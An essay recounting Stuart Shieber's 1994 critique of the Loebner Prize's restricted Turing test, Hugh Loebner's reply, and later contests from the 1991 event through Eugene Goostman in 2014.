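# Stuart Shieber's "Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test" and Hugh Loebner's reply

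## The 1991 contest and the exchange it led to

The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, was an annual contest for computer programs that hold typed conversations. Each year, the program that the judges ranked most human-like won a cash prize. Stuart Shieber, a computational linguist at Harvard, criticized the contest in the June 1994 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The same issue included a reply from the prize's founder, Hugh Loebner, and a short rejoinder from Shieber. They disagreed about what such a contest can measure and whether a prize helps a science that is still far from its goal.

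### The Turing test, ELIZA and PARRY

The contest was modeled on the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper as a way to test for intelligent behavior without first defining thought. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, on any subject and in any manner the judge likes, and then says which is which. If judges cannot tell, Turing argued, they have the same grounds for calling the machine intelligent as they have for the person. Passing the test is supposed to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since an intelligent machine could still give itself away. Turing also predicted that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often confuse this forecast with the test itself. In *The Turing Test*, a review of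 an anthology that Shieber edited in 2004, Rapaport reports Shieber's point that the forecast concerns a weaker test, and that elsewhere Turing gave a figure of at least a hundred years.

Simple programs that could hold a rudimentary conversation appeared in the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, which imitates a psychotherapist who follows Carl Rogers's method of repeating patients' statements back to them. ELIZA looks for keywords, swaps the pronouns and returns the sentence as a question. In a sample printed in Discover (1992), a user complains that the program never argues, and it responds with a question about why the user thinks so. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, but according to Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, she once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

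The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby created PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. In 1972 Colby and three co-authors gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the simulation. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) thinks this was perhaps the first controlled experiment modeled on Turing's test. It was much narrower than Turing's proposal, because the psychiatrists read finished transcripts and could not ask their own questions.

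### Setting up the contest

Loebner ran Crown Industries, which made portable dance floors and folding table legs, according to The Dartmouth's *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999). He had trained as a sociologist and had once hoped to write a program that would pass the Turing test. He pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test, and his only two conditions were that the contest be held every year and that it always have a winner. His friend Robert Epstein, a psychologist who had directed the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, organized the contest. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University, chaired the prize committee, which included Weizenbaum and the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine. Shieber was not on the committee but served as one of the referees at the contest.

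Epstein described the planning in *AI Magazine* (1992) and updated the article for *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), which he co-edited with Roberts and Beber. Planning took the committee almost two years. It dropped Turing's pairing of one machine with one person because it saw no way to match each program with an equally able human, and because it could not rank the programs against one another using separate pairs. Instead, about ten judges would each converse through about ten terminals, some connected to programs and the rest to confederates, the hidden humans with whom the judges compared the programs.

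Nobody on the committee thought that a program of 1991 could survive an open conversation, so they protected the programs with two rules. Each terminal carried a posted topic, and the judge had to keep to it. The programmers chose their own topics. The second rule forbade the judges "trickery or guile": they were to talk as they would with another person. With these two rules the contest became a restricted Turing test, and the committee was still arguing over the topic rule on the evening before the event. (If the topic is clothing, may a judge ask what Michael Jordan wears, or is that a sly way of finding out whether the terminal knows about basketball?)

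The organizers deliberately chose laypeople as judges. They advertised in a newspaper, requiring little more than typing ability, and about forty people applied. According to Seibel, who interviewed two of them, the organizers had the applicants talk to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, then asked whether they had been talking to a person or a computer. More than half said a person. The committee picked ten judges between 19 and 48 years old who knew no computer science, including an auto mechanic, a hypnotist and a teacher.

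On the scoring form, each judge ranked all the terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line through the list to separate the supposed computers from the supposed humans. Only the ranking decided the prize. Shieber writes that the best average rank won, while Epstein writes that it was the best median rank. The committee collected the lines only for information, but nearly everything people later quoted about the contest comes from them. The committee told the judges in advance that at least two terminals were human and at least two were not. Epstein adds that a program whose median rank equaled or beat that of a human confederate would have passed "a modern variant" of the Turing test.

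### 8 November 1991

The contest took place on a Friday afternoon at the Computer Museum in Boston, before an audience that Epstein puts at 200 and the museum at almost 300. The conversations ran on large screens around an auditorium while A. K. Dewdney, a *Scientific American* columnist, gave commentary. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) reports that Dennett, in his opening remarks, placed the event at "the paper airplane stage".

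The contest started late because three of the rented computers in the confederates' room would not connect to the judges' terminals. The organizers had planned for six programs and four confederates, but after almost two hours of repairs the committee went ahead with two confederates, the minimum it had announced to the judges. That left eight terminals. According to Shieber, the committee also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that the reporters present could meet their deadlines.

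The seven-minute figure may be too low. Epstein says the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes, and the time stamps on the published excerpts fit his figure better. Shieber prints an exchange from 1:11 and Epstein prints one from 2:55, an hour and three quarters later. Eight rounds of 13 minutes would take almost exactly that long. Eight rounds of seven minutes would take less than an hour, so they would fit only if the breaks between them were very long. Either way, each round was longer than the five minutes in Turing's forecast.

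The six programs' topics were Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, problems in relationships, second-grade school topics and "whimsical conversation". Of the two confederates, Lisette Gozo discussed women's clothing and Cynthia Clay discussed Shakespeare. Most of the programs did badly. When asked which foods go with a martini, the martini program answered twice that it really couldn't say. The second-grade program could not answer most questions.

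### The verdicts

The two confederates ranked first and second. The whimsical conversation program, a version of the commercial product PC Therapist, ranked third and earned its author, Joseph Weintraub, $1,500 and a bronze medal.

People were surprised by where the judges drew the line between programs and humans. Ten judges each gave a verdict on six programs, and eight of those 60 verdicts were "human". Weintraub's program received five of these, Colby's entry on relationships two, and the simulated seven-year-old one. (According to the museum's newsletter, four programs fooled somebody, but Shieber and Epstein both give the breakdown above, in which only three did.) Before the contest, Quine had told The Harvard Crimson (*Computer Contest to Be Held*, 1991) that he did not think anybody would be fooled.

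Eight errors in 60 is a rate of 13 percent. For Weintraub's program alone the rate was 50 percent, well above the 30 percent that Turing had forecast for the end of the century, but Turing's judges could ask whatever they liked, while Weintraub's were given a topic on which hardly any reply could count as wrong. Of the 77 spectators who handed in their own forms, only five took Weintraub's program for a person, and those who claimed expertise in computer science did no better than the rest. Spectators could confer and judges could not, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the 50 percent figure owed a lot to the situation of those ten particular judges.

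The breakdown in the confederates' room may have caused one or two more errors. With only two humans left, a judge who mistook one of them for a computer could meet the announced minimum number of humans only by labeling a program as human. Shieber raised this problem, and he quotes Epstein's reply from a letter to Harry Lewis, another committee member. Epstein wrote that the instructions could have forced such a mistake in at most two cases, which is about what Shieber had estimated. He added that two of the ten judges had ignored the instructions and labeled only one terminal as human.

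Some judges made the opposite mistake and took Clay for a computer. At least one reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. She also seemed less human because she quoted long passages word for word and her replies appeared on the screen all at once instead of letter by letter.

The accounts disagree on how many judges made this mistake, though Shieber's argument does not depend on the number. Shieber says three. Epstein, in a letter that Shieber quotes a few pages later without remarking on the difference, says that two judges mistook a confederate for a computer. Seibel and the museum's newsletter also give two, and Discover gives three. The 2009 version of Epstein's article contradicts his letter by giving three, whom it identifies as Judges 1, 5 and 10. However, the article reports that each of them *ranked* Clay below at least one program. A judge could do that and still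 draw the line between humans and computers beneath both, leaving Clay on the human side. If one of the three did so, three judges ranked Clay below a program but only two classified Clay as a computer. That is a guess, and only the scoring forms could confirm it.

### The later contests and the exchange in print

The result got a lot of press coverage. The museum's newsletter lists front-page stories in New York, Boston and San Jose, and Shieber cites the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, until Dennett, on behalf of the committee, threatened to sue.

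A second contest followed on 15 December 1992 at the Cambridge Center. The committee had worried that Weintraub owed his first victory to his choice of topic, and Epstein writes that in 1992 it favored programs with a clear subject. Only three programs competed, down from six. Weintraub won again, with the topic "men vs. women" and, in Shieber's view, the same strategy as before. He won a third time in December 1993, in San Diego, with a program that talked about liberals and conservatives. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993), whose editor was one of the eight judges, printed long extracts. Five of the judges that year mistook a human confederate who was discussing abortion for a program.

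Shieber wrote his critique within months of the first contest, and Harvard issued it as a technical report. He was still revising it in March 1994, when it included a postscript on Weintraub's second win. The exchange was published in *Communications of the ACM*, volume 37, number 6, as Shieber's "Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test" (pages 70–78), Loebner's "In Response" (pages 79–82), and Shieber's "On Loebner's Lessons" (pages 83–84). Ten years later, Shieber left the dispute out of his anthology of writings on the Turing test. Rapaport noticed that the book cites the 1994 paper but doesn't discuss Loebner or the contest.

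Shieber argues that the contest serves no clear scientific purpose, because a test restricted enough to give the programs of the time a chance rewards superficial tricks. He also argues that a prize can spur a technology only when the goal is just beyond what is already possible. In his view, a yearly prize for human-like conversation, offered long before the underlying science exists, diverts effort from research that might one day produce that science.

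Shieber grants, for the sake of argument, that Turing's open-ended test is sound. Philosophers such as Ned Block and John Searle had argued that behavior alone cannot establish intelligence. Shieber calls their objections important, and a further reason to doubt the prize, but he sets them aside.

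## How restricting the test rewarded tricks

### Why the judge must be free to ask anything

Shieber objects that the restricted test no longer supports Turing's inference from a machine's behavior to its intelligence. If judges fail to identify a machine while keeping to one topic and avoiding questions meant to expose it, they learn only that it can match a small and favorable part of human behavior. An anonymous reviewer of his paper thought a meaningful test needed every condition Turing assumed, including unlimited subject matter, unlimited time and a judge who knows that one of the two parties is a machine.

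*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) put the point mathematically. If enough darts are thrown at random at a board that is partly red, the share that land in the red shows roughly how much of the board is red, including the places no dart has hit. The board stands for every conversation a judge could start, and the red area for those the machine can handle sensibly. Suppose that handling half of all possible conversations counts as a general ability to converse, and that a machine passes by handling three quarters of a random sample of *k* conversations. The chance that a machine without the ability passes is then less than e^(−k/16), about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

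The calculation holds only if the judges can ask about anything. In 1991 each programmer picked the topic to which the judges had to keep. Shieber calls the general problem the "cooked demo". If a questioner stays with what the program can handle, the transcript will look convincing to outsiders but will be no evidence of any wider ability.

Dennett had given a similar warning in 1985, before he chaired the prize committee. Shieber quotes Dennett's remark that tacit limits on the judges' questions often lead to "drastic overestimation of the powers of actually existing computer systems". Epstein disagreed, telling The Guardian that Turing would have changed the test in the same way had he been alive.

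### What a topic leaves out

The committee hoped that posting a topic would make the programs' job easier. Shieber replies that the committee confused a domain with a task. A domain is a subject area, such as finance, and a task is a defined job within it, such as withdrawing money from an account. In 1994 machines could already hand out cash but could not reliably transcribe a spoken request to transfer funds, so a task's domain is a poor guide to its difficulty. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, would have gained nothing by building one that multiplied only even numbers. Similarly, the contest restricted what the programs had to talk about, but they still had to hold a natural conversation.

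Shieber doubts that the rule even restricted the subject. Before the contest, the committee and the referees tried to settle what a judge could ask about Washington, DC. Somebody suggested allowing anything you might say to a stranger in the next seat on an airplane. That would allow asking whether the city has any zoos. Asking whether there are many marmosets in Washington sounds odd, but asking whether there are many in the Washington zoo sounds fine. It is unclear whether this last question is about Washington or about marmosets, and one referee wanted to rule it out.

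The problem came up during the contest too. Somebody asked Cynthia Clay, the confederate whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees could not agree on whether the question was allowed. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare. Her answer drew on both Hamlet's character and Cuomo's reputation, so a program that knew only the plays would have had no answer.

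Shieber concludes that the committee limited neither the domain nor the task. The 1994 contest, the last with set topics, suggests that this is too strong. Thomas Whalen won it with a program that matched questions about one subject to prepared answers. Hutchens (1996) argues in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that the restriction suited this program perfectly, and that the program struggled a year later when judges could ask about anything. So a fixed topic did make questions easier to predict, and in 1994 it rewarded a program that tried to answer them.

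### The questions the rules forbade

The ban on "trickery or guile" is harder to defend, because even the person who knew the winning program best failed twice to name a permitted way of exposing it. At the press conference after the 1991 contest, Shieber asked Joseph Weintraub how he would unmask his own winning program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it word for word. The referees had discussed that method the night before, and it broke the rules. When Shieber told him so, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rules.

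A judge who obeyed the rules could still notice a bad reply. Weintraub's program gave many, and its success depended on his choosing a topic in which bad replies would seem acceptable.

### Parry's finesse

The program worked much as ELIZA had. When a judge wrote that it had been a long day and the weather was unpleasant, and asked for a joke to lift the clouds, the program replied, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." Shieber thinks the word "weather" or "clouds" triggered this stock line. The program then took another of the judge's sentences, "Now I think I'm ready for some fun", changed "I" to "you", added the standard opening "Why do you need to tell me", and ended with a long groan.

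This method fails on only slightly more complicated sentences. The same judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" The program asked what made the judge think "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i". A person would have dropped "aren't you". The program kept it and swapped the pronoun because it only substituted words and did not analyze the sentence.

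A reply like that would plainly be a failure in a conversation about Burgundy. But Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which Shieber considers a style rather than a topic. A judge could take the program's nonsense for whimsy and any reply that happened to be apt for wit. Shieber calls the entry unfalsifiable and compares it with Racter, a program that wrote free verse, in which mistakes are just as hard to identify. He also thought that Weintraub had found a loophole fairly and deserved to win. "Unfalsifiable" is a slight exaggeration, since five of the ten judges did mark the program as a computer, but no other program fooled more than two.

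Shieber used the term "parry's finesse" for giving a program a persona or style in which evasive or nonsensical answers are in character. The name comes from PARRY, Kenneth Colby's simulated paranoid patient. Paranoid patients often ignore questions and change the subject, so when PARRY failed to follow an interview, psychiatrists could take this as a symptom. Weizenbaum parodied Colby's experiment by announcing a model of infantile autism that never responded, and so could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

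Something close to the parody later happened by accident. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, print a transcript from 2014 in which the program Cleverbot sent only blank replies, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge marked it "unsure", which the organizers counted in the program's favor.

A program could also use the contest's rules as an excuse not to answer a question. In the 1993 contest, a judge asked a program with the topic "bad marriage" how many times it had been married. It replied, "According to the rules, I can't tell you anything personal about myself", and said that it was a psychoanalyst and the judge was on the couch. According to Education Week (1994), the program placed second of three.

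### A possible bias in the scoring

Shieber suspects that the announced minimum of two humans added to the errors of 1991. Only two confederates were left, so a judge who dismissed one of them as a program had to call some program human to reach the minimum. A judge who took a program for a person was not forced into a second error, because they could mark three terminals as human and still classify both confederates correctly. With the planned four confederates, a judge could have dismissed Clay and still had three real people to choose from.

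In his letter to Harry Lewis, Epstein put the number of forced errors at two at most. He also pointed out that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one confederate, which suggests that it had really impressed them. Shieber attributed the high rankings to PARRY's finesse. He was not reassured that two judges had ignored the minimum, and he said the two forced errors were exactly his point.

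Epstein's figures leave less room for bias than either man allowed. A judge who marked only one terminal as human must have marked at least one of the two confederates as a computer. Both judges who ignored the minimum therefore made this mistake, and if only two judges made it, as Epstein wrote, they were these two. The rule cannot have forced their verdicts, since they ignored it. It therefore forced no errors on Epstein's count, and at most one of the eight on Shieber's, in which three judges mistook Clay for a computer.

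### Lifting the limits

In 1995 the organizers lifted the restrictions and let the judges raise any subject and use any trick they liked. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years, which is what one would expect if the restrictions had been helping them. However, the judges that year all came from the computer industry (most were computer journalists) and knew how such programs fail, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the new rules and how much from the new judges.

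The 1993 contest provides a little evidence about the effect of topic limits, because it kept them and changed almost everything else. Eight journalists spent 18 minutes at each terminal, and there were five confederates, so the minimum of two humans put no pressure on the judges. According to the results in Education Week, judges mistook a person for a program seven times and never mistook a program for a person, although two judges ranked Weintraub's program above a confederate. His topic was now liberals and conservatives, which gave the program less excuse for nonsense than his 1991 topic had. One judge told the program that its reply was trite and had not answered the question. A former judge writes in American Heritage that at a contest with one topic per terminal, a couple of questions were always enough to tell a program from a person. A topic limit alone, then, was not enough to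 fool judges. In 1991 it was combined with a topic that excused nonsense and judges who had little experience with computers.

The prize continued to reward tricks after the restrictions ended. Weintraub won again in 1995 with a program that still relied on keywords and garbled versions of the judges' words. Whalen, who lost to him, blamed his own refusal to use non sequiturs. He had found that judges tolerated non sequiturs more readily than "I don't know".

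Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, then set out to show that the contest was futile by winning it with a month's work. He studied the transcripts of past contests and noticed that judges mostly recognized programs by their word-for-word repetition. His program, HeX, first looked for a keyword with a prepared reply that it had not yet used. If it found none, it checked for the usual traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke. Next, it strung words together at random, using statistics on which words tend to follow which. If the output contained too few of the judge's keywords, HeX used one of several hundred templates to turn the judge's sentence into a non sequitur. Hutchens also simulated typing errors and pauses for thought, because the judges could watch the letters appear.

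Hutchens wrote all this down before the 1996 contest, and the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* confirms that he won it. His success is a problem for the view that freer questioning would be enough. Gibberish was the method that Weintraub had named and the referees had forbidden, and once it was allowed, Hutchens wrote replies to it.

These results are better explained by the rule that the best program wins, however poor it is. Loebner wanted this rule, and in *Why a Loebner Prize* he writes that entrants compete with one another, not with somebody's idea of a perfect program. If every entry depends on tricks, the one with the best tricks will win, whatever the judges ask. The restrictions help explain why five people took Weintraub's program for human in 1991, but they cannot explain why he won in 1995.

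The shortness of the conversations seems to have mattered less than one might expect. One early entrant did exploit the time limit, with a program that typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions. But judges at the 2000 contest were right 91 percent of the time after five minutes and 93 percent after fifteen, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). Expertise does not fully protect judges from being fooled, either. An Oxford philosophy professor and his students took part in nine tests at the 2008 contest and wrote afterwards that telling programs from people had been easy, but Warwick and Shah reply that the group got only five of the nine right. The winning program that year, Elbot, fooled three of 12 judges, according to IOL's *UK university holds AI test*.

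### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organized tests at the Royal Society in London, with no limits on what the judges could ask. Each judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a program and a person at the same time. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy who was not fluent in English, fooled ten of its 30 judges. Warwick announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

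Goostman's persona was another case of parry's finesse. When a judge asked how heavy it was, the program said that its grandfather had taught it not to give out information about itself, then asked where the judge was from. The judge, a robotics expert, still marked it as human. Another decided it was a teenage boy whose first language was not English. Whalen had tried something similar in 1995, when his program played a barely literate cleaner who worked nights and so missed the evening's television. The rules no longer limited what a program had to know, but a well-chosen character could still lower the judges' expectations.

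Shieber rejected Warwick's claim within days. He argued that to pass, a program must leave the judges unable to do better than guess, so that with one person and one machine they are right half the time. Goostman's judges were right almost 70 percent of the time. The organizers had taken their pass mark of 30 percent from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, which Shieber thought described a much easier test. He also thought the conversations were far too short. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist and one of the judges, estimated that he might average four or five exchanges with each party. The two Goostman transcripts that Warwick and Shah print are about that long, with six messages from the judge in one and four in the other.

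Shieber found the same tricks in Goostman as in ELIZA. He pointed to a conversation in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has. It answered something between two and four, perhaps three, and gave the same answer when he asked about an ant.

Warwick and Shah defend the pass mark by saying that Turing never stated any other figures. They also complain about critics who chat with a program online, knowing what it is, and then declare that it is obviously a machine. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that they would have spotted Goostman on the day, but saying that a camel has three legs is a bad answer even when the questioner knows it comes from a program. Their main argument is that passing the test has nothing to do with human-like intelligence and shows only that a program can fool some people for a short time. If they are right, a pass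 no longer supports the conclusion for which Turing proposed the test, and Shieber thought that ELIZA had arguably already fooled people in this way in the 1960s.

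## Whether the prize came too early, and Loebner's answer

In 2014, more than twenty years after the first Loebner contest, the program Eugene Goostman still relied on the kind of trick that had won it. Shieber's second argument may explain why entrants in such contests keep using tricks. In 1991 nobody knew how to build a program that could hold an open conversation, so the prize was bound to go to a program that couldn't. He thought a prize could advance a technology only if its purpose was clear and its task was just beyond what people could already do.

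### The Kremer prize

Shieber took his model from human-powered flight. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor, which Bryan Allen pedaled around the course. According to Shieber, nobody was trying to build such an aircraft in 1959, and the prize was clearly meant to get people to start. The task was also feasible without new basic science, because engineers already understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the limits of the human body. By contrast, nobody ever collected the prize that the Paris newspaper *La Justice* once offered for a nonstop human-powered flight to Versailles and back. At the time, a hop of one meter, ten centimeters off the ground, could win an award.

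Only British entrants could win the original £5,000 Kremer prize, so MacCready, an American, could not have won under the 1959 terms. In 1973 Kremer raised the sum to £50,000 and let in other nationalities. Aeromodeller (1979) gives 50,000 as the amount MacCready's team won. (Smithsonian magazine's *The First Human-Powered Flight* gives $100,000, probably a generous conversion.) This history complicates the example a little, because good timing may not have been enough without a sponsor willing to change the rules.

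Shieber's claim that nobody was building human-powered aircraft in 1959 seems roughly right. Enthusiasts had formed a committee at Cranfield, and he quotes one of its founders saying that people could fly if somebody put up a prize. The offer worked quickly. According to the University of Southampton's *1961*, three postgraduates there began designing an aircraft for the competition in early 1960 and flew it the next year. The figure of eight took another 16 years, so a task "just beyond" current technology can still take a long time.

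Shieber could find no comparable purpose in the Loebner Prize. Its application form mentioned furthering "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior". Computerworld quoted Loebner as saying that people had been discussing the Turing test and AI but nobody was doing anything about it. Shieber objected that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence had several thousand members. Loebner replied that the magazine had misquoted him and that he had meant only the Turing test. Others hoped the contest would teach the public about AI, but Shieber thought it produced publicity and little understanding. The organizers had told The Guardian they were confident a system would pass within 10 to 20 years. Dennett suggested to Shieber that people would learn something about social psychology from the contest long before they learned much about AI. Shieber answered that nobody had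 designed it as a controlled experiment.

### Springs on shoes

Shieber imagines a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time to show what happens when a prize comes too early. The imagined prize starts in 1492 and, like Loebner's, rewards the best entry every year, here the highest flight. A clever man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short for his rivals to invent the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, so they build bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has hardly advanced, because everyone is still making springs.

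In fact a lot had happened in those 25 years. Leonardo was studying anatomy and the flight of birds. His flying machines were useless, but studies like these eventually contributed to the technologies behind the Gossamer Condor. A yearly contest would not have rewarded this work for four centuries, because it didn't help anyone jump higher. Shieber thought AI was in the same position. Researchers had produced many small results, some of which might one day matter a great deal, but these gave a program no advantage in a Turing test.

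The committee head's announcement parallels a real speech Epstein gave after the 1991 contest, in which he said the day had taught him that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years". When Weintraub won again in 1992, Shieber added to his paper that "bigger springs had prevailed".

### An award for discoveries

Shieber wanted Loebner to pay for discoveries instead. A committee would occasionally give an award for a particular result from any field, and would give none if nothing deserved it. The result would have to be original, important and technically sound, and serve Turing's goal, but it would not have to help a program win a contest that year. Researchers in the relevant fields would check the results and make the nominations. Eminent people from a wider range of fields would choose the winner, so that the award did not simply follow the conventional wisdom in AI.

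Shieber compared this with the Leibniz award for automatic theorem proving, which the Fredkin Foundation endowed in 1983. The award offered $100,000 for the first major new theorem proved with essential help from a theorem-proving program. Two smaller prizes would reward good work in the meantime, and Shieber considered one of them, the Current Prize for promising ongoing research, very close to his own proposal.

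The later history of these prizes is discouraging. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) took over running them in the mid-1980s. The AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* lists three awards of the Milestone Prize, for foundational work, and two of the Current Prize, all between 1983 and 1991, but none of the Leibniz Prize. It says that the prizes have lost their funding and that no more are planned. The Leibniz Prize was no longer offered when AI systems proved major theorems in 2026.

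Expert judges may be better than a contest at telling a discovery from a trick, but someone still has to fund the award through years of little apparent progress. Loebner's contest gave its sponsor an event to watch every year, and it lasted until 2019.

### Loebner's reply

Loebner gave three reasons for his prize. The main one was to develop the Turing test. Philosophers and AI researchers had discussed it for decades, he wrote, but nobody had formally tried it, and he thought this alone justified the first contest. He cited the title of Shieber's article as proof that the contest would advance the study of the test. He had a point, since the disputes about judges, topics and pass marks became much more concrete once somebody had to run a contest.

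Loebner also wanted to advance AI. He called himself "an unrepentant utopian" who looked forward to total unemployment, with machines doing all the work. He expected the contests to measure the field's progress, and he did not mind that the early winners were primitive, because their weakness would encourage others to enter.

The third purpose was a social experiment. Loebner had learned from chaos theory that a tiny disturbance can have very large effects. He supposed that years of talk about the Turing test had built up "potential social energy" in AI, and that one person might release it by offering a prize.

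Loebner made two replies to the story of the springs. First, he had insisted on an annual contest and prize so that people would have time for long-term goals. An entrant who was not ready one year could count on another contest the next. Second, he argued that research on springs would have been useful anyway. Mozart complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside. If people had seriously tried to fly with springs early on, they might have understood stress and strain sooner and built a coach with better suspension. Likewise, Loebner's prize might not lead to AI by the most direct path, but it could prove useful in unexpected ways.

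On the alternative award, Loebner wrote in the journal that he had "no patent on prizes" and looked forward to "The Shieber Prize", according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity*. Shieber's short rejoinder follows in the same issue of the journal.

The joke about the Shieber Prize contains a serious argument. Loebner was spending his own money and wasn't stopping anyone else from rewarding basic research. His prize could hold back the science only by drawing away people or funds, or by giving the field's funders a false picture of it.

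### What a yearly prize pays

Invented figures make Loebner's claim about long-term work easier to judge. Suppose a sponsor has $20,000 to spend over ten years. A researcher needs all ten years to build a program that can really hold a conversation, and until she finishes, her versions lose to a hobbyist's tricks. If the sponsor pays $2,000 a year for the best entry, the hobbyist collects $18,000 over the first nine years and the researcher gets $2,000 in the tenth. If the sponsor saves the money for the first program to reach a fixed standard, the researcher gets all $20,000.

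Loebner was right that a yearly contest would still be there when a researcher finished her work. It also protects her from bad luck, because if a rival finished a month earlier and won, she could try again the next year, whereas a one-off prize would be gone. But a yearly contest pays her nothing while she works, and she would have to win it ten times to collect as much as the one-off prize would have paid at once.

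The answer changes if her unfinished program can already beat programs that rely on tricks. If it is the best entry every year from the fourth on, she collects $14,000 by the end of the tenth year and has some income while she works. So Loebner and Shieber's underlying disagreement is about whether partial scientific progress makes a program better at conversation.

*Human-Computer Conversation*, a survey by Wilks and Catizone, two computational linguists at the University of Sheffield, provides some evidence for Shieber's view. It describes research systems of the 1970s that reasoned about what the user meant but had vocabularies of a few dozen words at most. Moving one word could leave such a system unable to understand anything. PARRY had no grammar and little knowledge of the world, but by matching the user's words against about 6,000 patterns, it could keep up a conversation for dozens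 of turns. The research systems would have lost badly to PARRY in a contest at the time.

Loebner's actual offer combined the two arrangements, with a yearly prize and $100,000 for passing the full test. The researcher in the example could win the $100,000 if her program passed. If it failed but was far better than any earlier program, she would get only the yearly prize, the same as the hobbyist. Shieber's award was meant for that kind of advance.

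### Who entered and who stayed away

Shieber's springs story implies that a premature prize will draw talented people away from research, as when they give up studying birds to work on shoes. His own evidence suggests that the Loebner Prize drew few. He wrote in 1994 that the entrants were "almost without exception amateurs", and that AI researchers stayed away because they knew that trying to win would not further the field. In *Inverting the Turing Test* (2011), a review of a book about the 2009 contest, he wrote that the AI community "pretty much ignores this sideshow". He thought the prize had done little for AI beyond spreading confusion about Turing's test.

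Dennett gave a similar explanation for the absence of serious laboratories. He told Salon, in *Artificial stupidity, Part 2*, that no team would spend years on a competent language system and then enter a contest in which a hobbyist's program could beat it. He also called passing the Turing test a poor research project because it needed "too much Disney and not enough science".

The prize used up some resources that might have gone to research. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation contributed $80,000 to the first contest, and a distinguished committee spent almost two years planning it. But on Shieber's evidence, the prize misled the public more than it diverted research. If the best researchers stay away, a contest among amateurs shows very little about the state of the science. Yet the newspapers reported the 1991 result as a breakthrough and Epstein took it as a sign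 of stagnation, both without justification.

CONVERSE, which won in 1997, is the best evidence for Loebner's side. David Levy's team built it with Wilks and Catizone, who worked in the field whose researchers Shieber said were staying away from the contest. Wilks and Catizone admit that they based it on hunches, not scientific research. Their main hunch, that a program should keep control of the conversation by having plenty to say, came from PARRY. But CONVERSE also used a commercial parser trained on statistics from real text, large networks of related words, a dictionary of proper names and patterns from a collection of recorded British conversations. They planned to follow it with a program that modeled the beliefs of the person it was talking to.

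They also say that only the Loebner competition had turned research and development back toward programs that performed robustly, and away from theories that never worked in practice. Shieber thought the contest could not do this. They had just won, so they had reason to think well of the contest, and they name no other research group that it influenced. Their claim that programs had only recently returned to PARRY's level is consistent with either side's position. Loebner could argue that a contest was exposing decades of impractical theory, while Shieber could reply that the theory was not ready and that a contest would naturally not show what it had achieved.

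The experience of Richard Wallace, who won in 2000 and 2001, also supports Loebner's case. When Salon asked him about the insistence on a contest every year, he said it had "certainly motivated" him. His program, ALICE, chose from a very long list of prepared replies and remembered nothing from one exchange to the next, so Shieber could fairly have called it a bigger spring. But Wallace also released its software for others to use, roughly the sort of by-product Loebner had in mind with Mozart's coach.

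Three programs competed in 1992, and according to Salon more than 40 entered ten years later. So Loebner's social experiment also encouraged some activity, though mostly among hobbyists who built such programs.

### The contest without its committee

After the exchange in print, Dennett and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow proposed a qualifying round, which Dennett, according to Salon, compared to the compulsory figures in ice skating. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or deal with arguments that left a premise unstated, and only those that did well would go on to the public show. Loebner refused, and Dennett and the rest of the committee resigned. Dennett complained that Loebner would not even consider postponing the contest for a year or so to make it respectable.

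Shieber had written that adjusting the rules would not help, because any test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward clever engineering over science. Salon is therefore not quite right to describe the committee's proposals as following his suggestions. The qualifying round might have attracted better entrants, but it would not have answered his objection.

The resignations left the contest with even less support among scientists. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize". Loebner reasoned that he would stop only when somebody won the grand prize, and that Minsky would then owe the winner $100. He therefore announced that Minsky was a co-sponsor.

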